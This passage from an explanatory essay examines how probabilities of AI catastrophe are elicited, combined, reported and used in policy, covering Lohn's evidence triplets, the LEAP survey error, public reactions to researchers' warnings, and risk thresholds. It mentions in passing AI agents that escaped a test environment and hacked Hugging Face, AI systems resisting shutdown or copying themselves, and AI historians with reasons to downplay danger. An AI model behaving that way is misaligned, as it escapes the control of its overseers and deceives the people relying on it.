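The first expert believes they understand the situation and that catastrophe is about as likely as drawing a spade from a deck of cards. The second knows almost nothing, and what little they know leans three to one against catastrophe. The second expert's 25% is also very sensitive to C, and would rise to 40% if C went from 0.001 to 0.002.

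Triplets can also show an unexpected source of disagreement. A sceptic with the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives catastrophe a probability of 0.1%, while a worried person with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives it 25%. Both see equally little evidence for catastrophe, but they disagree about how strong the evidence against it is. Lohn offers this as a mathematical possibility, and nobody has asked the two camps for their triplets.

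To combine two experts, an analyst multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other. Where one expert's C meets the other's N, the product counts as conflict. Dempster's rule throws the conflict away and scales up the rest so that it adds up to one. Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance instead. Lohn applies both to experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe:

| What the remaining 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
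|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty that it won't happen | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty that it won't happen | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

In the second row, the experts agree on catastrophe to a degree of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe to a degree of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. Dempster's rule discards the remaining 0.29, where they conflict, and divides by the 0.71 that is left, so Belief is 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Multiplying the odds of two people who both started at 50% gives the same result, so Dempster's rule also needs independent evidence. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a version of the geometric mean.

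Dempster's rule behaves worst when experts strongly disagree, which is the usual situation with AI risk. If one expert gives [0.99, 0, 0.01] and another gives [0, 0.99, 0.01], about 98% of the total is conflict. Discarding it leaves a Belief of 50% and almost no ignorance, despite the experts' disagreement. If the first expert's certainty rises from 99% to 99.9%, the combined Belief jumps to 91%. If both experts are certain of opposite answers, the result is undefined because the rule divides zero by zero.

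Dempster's rule can give absurd results when there are more than two outcomes, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed in the 1980s. Suppose one expert puts 99% on a harmless future and 1% on an AI-driven war, while another puts 99% on an AI takeover and 1% on the same war. The war is the only outcome both experts allow, so Dempster's rule makes it certain. Yager's rule avoids this by assigning nearly everything to ignorance, which better reflects the experts' disagreement but gives a minister very little information. Lohn accepts that the variety of rules and their strange results are an important shortcoming.

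The main reply to Lohn is that a decision still needs a single weight. If a safeguard is worth buying only when the risk is above 5%, the triplet of the ignorant expert in the table doesn't settle whether to buy it, because Belief is far below 5% and Plausibility is far above it. Anyone who buys the safeguard is treating the risk as more than 5%, even if they never write down a number. Formulas for turning a triplet into one number give different results. Tammet and colleagues describe a standard one that assigns half of the ignorance to each outcome, which would put this expert at about 50%, twice Lohn's figure.

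That is a good argument for keeping the probability, which Lohn also wants to do. He suggests that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence for the catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is. The answers are useful even if nobody combines them with a formula. For example, hearing "25%, but I know almost nothing" gives an official a reason to fund research that hearing only "25%" does not.

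### A vote share reported as a probability

A group's forecast can also be misreported. In November 2025, the first report from LEAP said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The panellists had instead estimated what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario ("slow", "moderate" or "rapid") best matched what had happened.

Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, compared this to an election. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, then showed how far apart the answers can be. Take a panellist who really does see a 23% chance of rapid progress. Suppose they expect 90% of the panel to choose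 "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it mistakenly if it isn't. The share they should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

This is the best answer under the panel's scoring rule, which penalises squared errors. Under a rule that penalised absolute errors, the same person should answer 20%, the more likely of the two outcomes.

The calculation also works backwards. If a panellist with the same view of their colleagues answered 23%, their own probability of rapid progress would be only about 4%, because 0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 20% ≈ 23%. If they instead thought the panel would be unanimous and correct, their own probability would be 23%. Some people may also have misread the question, as one superforecaster admitted to doing. We can't tell from the published average which of these happened.

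By early December the institute had corrected its text, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". Its researchers defended the question on the grounds that they can count the panel's votes in 2030 but can't score a private opinion about whether progress was rapid. One of them, Ezra Karger, added that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings, so the criticism did not greatly affect the results. titotal accepted both points and noted that the problem concerned only one of 18 questions. But titotal also wanted forecasters to be asked the direct question, followed by one about the panel's most common answer or the share who would agree. That seems right, because the direct question is the one readers care about, and either follow-up can still test the forecasters.

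Bouchard also objected that there was no option for less progress than the "slow" scenario, which already included household robots that can load a dishwasher. The correction doesn't address this objection. Someone who expected AI to stall could only predict votes for "slow", and the scenario's description may have made rapid progress seem more normal. One of the report's authors replied that some participants thought the slow scenario had already happened.

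The panel's 2026 question about AGI is clearer because the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the *probability* that most panellists would agree that AGI exists, and reported the answer as that probability.

### A complaint about one adjective

In a survey wave published in February 2026, the institute asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. A blog post summarising the results called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting.

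Good Judgment objected that "bullish" was the wrong word. The post left out a passage from the full report in which forecasters doubted that an early win would mean much. Many who gave early dates shared this doubt. They expected AI to pass the test soon partly because they thought the test's design favoured AI.

The complaint is partly fair, because "bullish" presents a forecast about a test as an attitude towards the technology. But Good Judgment has a commercial interest in how people see this contest. The post also acknowledged the disagreement, since its first sentence on the subject said that the significance of the achievement "is debated". Giving the superforecasters' main reason for the early date would have prevented the dispute. By the institute's count, AI models probably reached the mark in July 2026, earlier than the superforecasters had expected.

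### A checklist for reporting

Someone publishing a group's probability of an AI catastrophe can check the following:

1. **The question.** Print the exact wording, with the outcome, the deadline and anything respondents had to assume. If they were predicting other people's answers, say so in the same sentence as the number.
2. **The people.** Say how many answered, how they were recruited and when they answered.
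3. **The method.** Name it, and give the result of at least one other method if the two differ by more than a factor of two.
4. **The spread.** Give the range of the middle half and the middle 90%, and use a logarithmic scale for small probabilities. Report opposed camps separately.
5. **Zeros.** Say how many people answered exactly zero and what happened to their answers.
6. **The period.** Say whether the risk is per year or for the whole period.
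7. **The evidence.** Say how sure people were of their own numbers and how much evidence they thought they had.
8. **The raw answers.** Publish them with the reasons, without names if necessary, so that others can recalculate the result.
9. **The headline.** Show it to someone who hasn't read the study and ask what question they think the respondents answered. Show it to a participant from each camp as well.

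For the five imaginary forecasters, a short report could read:

In December 2026 we asked five colleagues for the probability that AI causes human extinction before 2100. Their answers were 0.01%, 0.4%, 3%, 10% and 50%. The median was 3%, the mean 12.7% and the geometric mean of odds 1.7%. All five had read much the same arguments, and three said they could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

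## Using the numbers in public debate and policy

Most people who hear a probability of extinction see only a percentage and the name of the person who gave it, without the question that was asked, the range of answers or the forecasters' reasons. In September 2026, millions of people who had never heard of p(doom) came across such a probability this way.

### Coxon's warning and Hubinger's number

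Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI. He left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). His post about leaving had more than 150 million views two days later (Forlini, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, 2026). Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million (Lichtenberg, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, 2026).

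Coxon gave no probability, but Evan Hubinger did in a reply that had more than 10 million views, according to Nairobi Law Monthly. Other researchers backed the warning, but they weren't all describing the same risk. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, who wrote that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come in the next few years. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term", but neither statement includes a number.

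Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whom reporters often cited in support, has given several estimates. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes two of them. The first is a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years, which Hinton called a reasonable figure to give governments. The second is "more than 50%" for "the existential threat", with no date. Spread evenly over 20 years, the first is about 5% per decade, half of Hubinger's minimum. The second is more than five times that minimum. Hinton agrees with Hubinger that the danger is serious, but his numbers could support an estimate much lower or much higher than Hubinger's.

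Scribner's report changed Hubinger's number as well, from "more than 10%" to a "non-zero chance", which would also be true of a one-in-a-billion risk. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* treats the forecast as a threat, although Hubinger's job is to prevent that outcome.

Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence. Lichtenberg thinks politicians reacted so quickly partly because voters had already turned against data centres. Forlini points to the AI agents that had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face that summer. Lichtenberg also suggests an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for what happens when a belief seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. True and false claims can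 both spread this way, so 150 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right.

### Objections to the bare number

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that most people who hear "10%" from Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, will assume it is an expert estimate based on evidence. But nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk similarly complains that the figure "sounds scientific" but rests on Hubinger's reputation. Hubinger did write "I personally think", but a personal opinion from someone with his job title can easily sound like a professional finding.

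Gold proposes warning people without using numbers. Coxon had just done that, and Forlini criticised his post as too vague for the public or regulators to act on. Axios called the researchers' warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". Forlini wanted documents, examples of reckless decisions and projects that someone could shut down. Neither adding nor removing a percentage would have provided these. Readers could take Gold's own statement that AI poses "serious risks" to mean a 1% risk or a 50% risk.

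Harford says people make some of these forecasts as small talk and others to gain attention or reputation. Even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision. He retells a story about a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never seriously considered that people might want it in laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a minister given only a p(doom) of 10% can't tell whether to worry more about engineered viruses or about AI systems that resist shutdown. Separate probabilities for each route to catastrophe would be more useful.

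### What a defined question would have changed

If Hubinger had given an exact outcome, date and probability, fewer people would have moved his deadline to 2030 or reduced his estimate to "non-zero". Readers could also have compared his forecast with others. Harford reports that the AI forecasters in the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%. Hubinger gave more than twice that probability to a far worse disaster, with a deadline 14 years earlier. The comparison shows readers how unusual his view is, though not whether he is wrong.

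A better question wouldn't have given him better evidence or shown how much of the 10% was ignorance. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes that inside a lab such a figure "can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty". Andrew Lohn's Belief and Plausibility are meant to solve this problem.

Much of this would fit in a short post. For example: "I'd put 12% on AI killing everyone by September 2036. That's my judgment, not a measurement, and many skilled forecasters say less than 1%." (The 12% is invented, since Hubinger gave only a minimum.)

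Two of the claims could have been tested within weeks. Coxon's most quoted sentence is about what the people building AI *believe*, and Marks added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. An anonymous survey at each company, with a defined question and results by seniority, would check both. There is already some evidence of wide concern. Lichtenberg reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. But the number of signatures doesn't show what share of the staff agrees, or how likely the signers think extinction is.

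### An hour of argument at Harvard

Surveys at a Harvard event provide a little evidence on how a public event about extinction changes people's estimates. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke there for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Attendees answered the same survey questions on their phones before and after. Of about 180 people, 89 completed both surveys and could be matched.

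Their average probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 stayed in the same range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* breaks the changes down by how much people said they had already heard about the subject. (The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.)

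| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, as we would expect if the arguments were new to them. The apparent reversal among experts comes from only two people. Average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest increase among people who had heard only a little about the subject. Kestin and Soares consider the link between higher estimates and higher confidence consistent with genuine updating, but a persuasive talk with a false conclusion would probably produce the same link.

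The study had no control group, so we can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of hearing an author make his case and being asked the same question twice. The audience had chosen to come, and Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. Forty people answered only the first survey. If those who left early were less impressed, the average change is too high. People rated their prior familiarity only after the event, and an hour with a specialist might have made some of them feel less knowledgeable.

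The survey also wasn't designed to test how hearing a probability affects people. To test Gold's objection, researchers could randomly give people one of four versions of the same warning: with no number, with "more than 10%", with a fully defined forecast, or with that forecast and the range of other people's answers. They could then measure belief, trust in the speaker and support for particular policies. A week later, they could ask what the deadline was, because so many people got Hubinger's deadline wrong.

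Effects on officials are harder to study. The Forecasting Research Institute believes its work has influenced important decisions but says it can't share many of the details, so outsiders can't judge how much the forecasts mattered.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the forecasts

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI hype, argue that governments shouldn't rely on these forecasts at all. They don't object to assigning probabilities to unique events in principle, or to private use of the forecasts. Their case, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, is that a government has to justify its decisions to people who disagree, and that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic:

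1. **Past cases.** A car insurer can count accidents among similar drivers. Past extinctions of animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents reveal nothing, in their view, about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
2. **A trusted model.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from huge asteroids, which nobody has seen hit the Earth, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how size relates to frequency. There is no comparable model of technological progress and politics.
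3. **A track record.** Someone who forecasts elections well deserves no special trust if they announce that aliens will land next year. Narayanan and Kapoor add that track records can't reveal whether a forecaster overestimates very rare events.

That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too close to zero to see on a graph. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that restricting AI development because of such numbers would limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

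The objection about models is the hardest to answer, since nobody has an equivalent of the asteroid calculation for AI. The objection about past cases is weaker, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that similarity to past events is a matter of degree, and parts of the problem have precedents, such as how governments respond to industrial accidents. They also recommend that anyone who trusts these numbers prefer superforecasters to AI experts. The XPT's first 38 results don't support that preference, because the two groups were about equally accurate overall and the experts did better on AI.

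### Can anyone measure skill at rare events?

The claim about track records rests on a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The first forecaster is better, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that we would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure of detecting the difference with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that overestimating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

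The totals are that large mainly because the two forecasters answer *different* questions, so luck swamps the small difference in skill. Also, only one question in a hundred is about an event rare enough to matter. Suppose instead that both forecasters answer the same questions, all about independent events with true probabilities below 1%. If ε is the 1% floor, the honest forecaster's average advantage in Brier score is ε²/3 per question, and the variance of the difference is about ε³/3. The number of questions needed is then

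N ≈ 1.645² × (ε³/3) / (ε²/3)² = 1.645² × 3/ε ≈ 810,

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that gives 95% confidence. That is about a billion times fewer than a trillion. A large exaggeration shows up even sooner. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, their own forecasts put the chance of that at only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

Eight hundred questions would be tedious for a person but easy for an AI forecaster. The method can't test much lower probabilities, because telling one in ten thousand from one in a million would take tens of thousands of questions. But the dispute in the XPT was between 0.38% and 3%, which is well within range. The results would show whether someone overestimates the probability of rare events in general, such as bank failures or dam collapses, but not whether that person understands AI. The problem of finding similar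 past cases would therefore remain.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules encourage high answers, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says zero and turns out to be wrong. They say an unsure forecaster should therefore choose the higher end of their range. But the best answer under these rules is the average, as they note in a footnote. Someone who thinks 0.1% and 10% equally likely to be right should answer 5.05%. Although that is about fifty times the lower figure, it is also the fair price for a bet, so the scoring rule hasn't inflated the answer.

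### "Negligible" is a forecast too

Molly Hickman's *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) replied to the essay within weeks. Hickman worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus at the time and had previously worked for the Forecasting Research Institute, but she was writing for herself. She points out that all policymakers have expectations about the future, whether or not they state them as numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", but readers will attach different numbers to "negligible", as Sherman Kent's colleagues did to "serious possibility".

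Hickman's best point is about the original essay's claim that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk. This claim is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event, which the essay says nobody can forecast, and she asks how much the risk would rise. A reader of the essay raised the same problem, that uncertainty counts against both sides. One possible answer is that people can sometimes judge the direction of an effect without knowing the size of the risk. For example, we can be confident that a smoke alarm makes a house safer without knowing how likely a fire is. But the effect of restricting AI is much more disputed, and the essay leaves the argument for its claim to a later essay.

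The fact that everyone makes forecasts doesn't show that anyone makes them well. Hickman's example of a useful number is the Metaculus probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. It rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion, while commentators were still confidently writing that Russia would not invade. The example supports forecasting wars, but wars have many precedents, so it doesn't answer the objection about AI.

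Another of Hickman's examples unintentionally supports her case. It contains two mistakes that readers could not have found if she had written "tiny", "unlikely" and "somewhat more worried" instead of giving numbers. She imagines a person who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, this person would raise their estimate of the risk to one in a thousand. Hickman calls this a tenfold change, but it is a thousandfold one. The estimates are also inconsistent, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is already ten times the person's total.

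The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Hickman says the exact spread of p(doom) estimates matters less than finding the warning signs that come before a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, and accept that skill at these forecasts is evidence of future skill. But they warn that the definitions are often too weak. For example, they agreed with Metaculus's 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but only because the question measures parity by performance in graduate exams.

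Later statements focus more on practical policy. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), sceptics and people who expect superintelligence soon both favour transparency from developers, independent audits and keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes advanced AI as transformative and calls for making society's resilience central to managing its risks. People with very different estimates can support these policies, but they will probably disagree over how much to spend on them, and then the estimates will matter.

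### Thresholds for action

Other industries use probabilities as limits. Axios remarks that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Under guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is generally intolerable for members of the public, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, whoever creates the risk must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying from AI is at least as high as the risk that AI causes extinction.

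| Forecast of extinction from AI | Average risk per year | Position on the British scale |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: more than 10% in ten years | More than 1 in 95 | Intolerable |
| XPT experts: 3% by 2100 | About 1 in 2,600 | Intolerable |
| XPT superforecasters: 0.38% by 2100 | About 1 in 20,000 | Must be reduced where practicable |

So even the superforecasters' median, which people often cite as reassuring, is about fifty times the level that the guidance treats as broadly acceptable.

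There are good reasons not to turn this table into law. Engineers can usually support their estimates with data on how often valves, engines and other parts fail, but forecasters of extinction have no such data. Whether the risk exceeds a limit would also depend on how the forecasts are averaged. For all XPT participants, the mean and the median are above the British limit and the geometric mean of odds is below it, so companies and campaigners would both have reason to lobby over which average to use.

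A government also can't use a probability of doom to work out what any particular policy would achieve. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrated this with asteroids. If everyone expects engineers to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the forecast risk is close to zero, but cancelling the deflection programme because of that forecast would be foolish.

A more useful approach is to work out how high the risk would have to be for a policy to be worth its cost. Suppose a policy would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe this century by a tenth, the catastrophe would kill 800 million people, and the government values each life at $1 million. The catastrophe would then cost $800 trillion, and the policy is worth buying if

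probability × 0.1 × $800 trillion > cost.

| Cost of the policy | Break-even probability | Superforecasters (2.1%) | Experts (12%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.0125% | Buy | Buy |
| $5 trillion | 6.25% | Don't buy | Buy |
| $20 trillion | 25% | Don't buy | Don't buy |

The two percentages are the XPT's medians for a catastrophe of this size by 2100. The groups' medians differ sixfold, but the difference affects only the middle row. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that multiplying a small probability by billions of lives will justify almost any measure, however drastic. Here the calculation doesn't justify the most expensive measure, though it would if the government counted everyone who might ever be born. They could also fairly object that the assumed cut of one tenth is as much a guess as the probability. But officials who reject the calculation still have to decide whether to spend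 the $10 billion.

Governments could also tie action to observable events. A law might require outside approval for training larger models once an evaluator finds that an AI system can copy itself and resist shutdown outside the laboratory. Forecasters could help choose such triggers beforehand, and courts would only have to decide whether the event had happened.

### Publishing odds against an opponent

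In December 2025, Ren and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published odds on more than thirty questions in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*. They aimed one question directly at AI Snake Oil, the name under which Narayanan and Kapoor used to publish. Ren and Khoja (2025) gave a 60% chance that by the end of November 2026 AI would "meaningfully outperform most trained humans" working without AI at forecasting geopolitical events. According to them, AI Snake Oil had predicted that this would not happen for at least a decade.

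The deadline passed a few days ago, and on the plain wording the answer looks like yes. The best AI systems roughly tied with ten professional forecasters on Metaculus over the summer, and most trained people are worse than those professionals. Ren and Khoja also listed two results that would settle the question, but it is less clear that either has happened. One was beating the best human forecasters, and a rough tie falls short of that. The other was a lower Brier score than a major forecasting platform on a representative set of questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that one founder's system turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, but a trader can pick the questions where the price looks wrong, so the profit doesn't prove better accuracy across a representative set.

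If the answer is yes, a forecast of 60% gets a Brier score of 0.16, and a forecast of 5% gets 0.90. AI Snake Oil's prediction had no probability, so it can't be scored this way, though it clearly looks worse now than when it was made. Narayanan and Kapoor treat skill at forecasting milestones as evidence, so by their own standard this should slightly reduce our trust in their other predictions about AI progress, but it has little bearing on whether AI will kill everyone.

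In other public exchanges, people commit to less. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, AI Futures Project expects AI to enter a self-improvement loop within "2 - 10 years". That claim has a deadline, but events can't prove it wrong until the ten years are over. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) came out of a challenge to a live debate, which Pinker declined in his own open letter because he thought it would be confrontational. The letters let readers compare the arguments, but the writers could also have given probabilities for a few events in the next two years.

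Ren and Khoja pose a question about extinction risk that can be answered without an extinction. They give an 80% chance that by 2060 historians will agree that humanity faced a risk of more than 33%, between 2025 and 2055, of a catastrophe killing over 95% of the people alive in 2025. If they trust those historians, their own estimate of the risk should be at least 0.8 × 33%, or about 26%. The historians would have far more evidence than anyone has today. But they would also know that the world had survived, and people who survive a danger often disagree about how close it came, as historians still do about the Cuban missile crisis. Ren and Khoja would also accept a consensus among historians who are AIs, and those AIs might have their own reasons to play down the danger.
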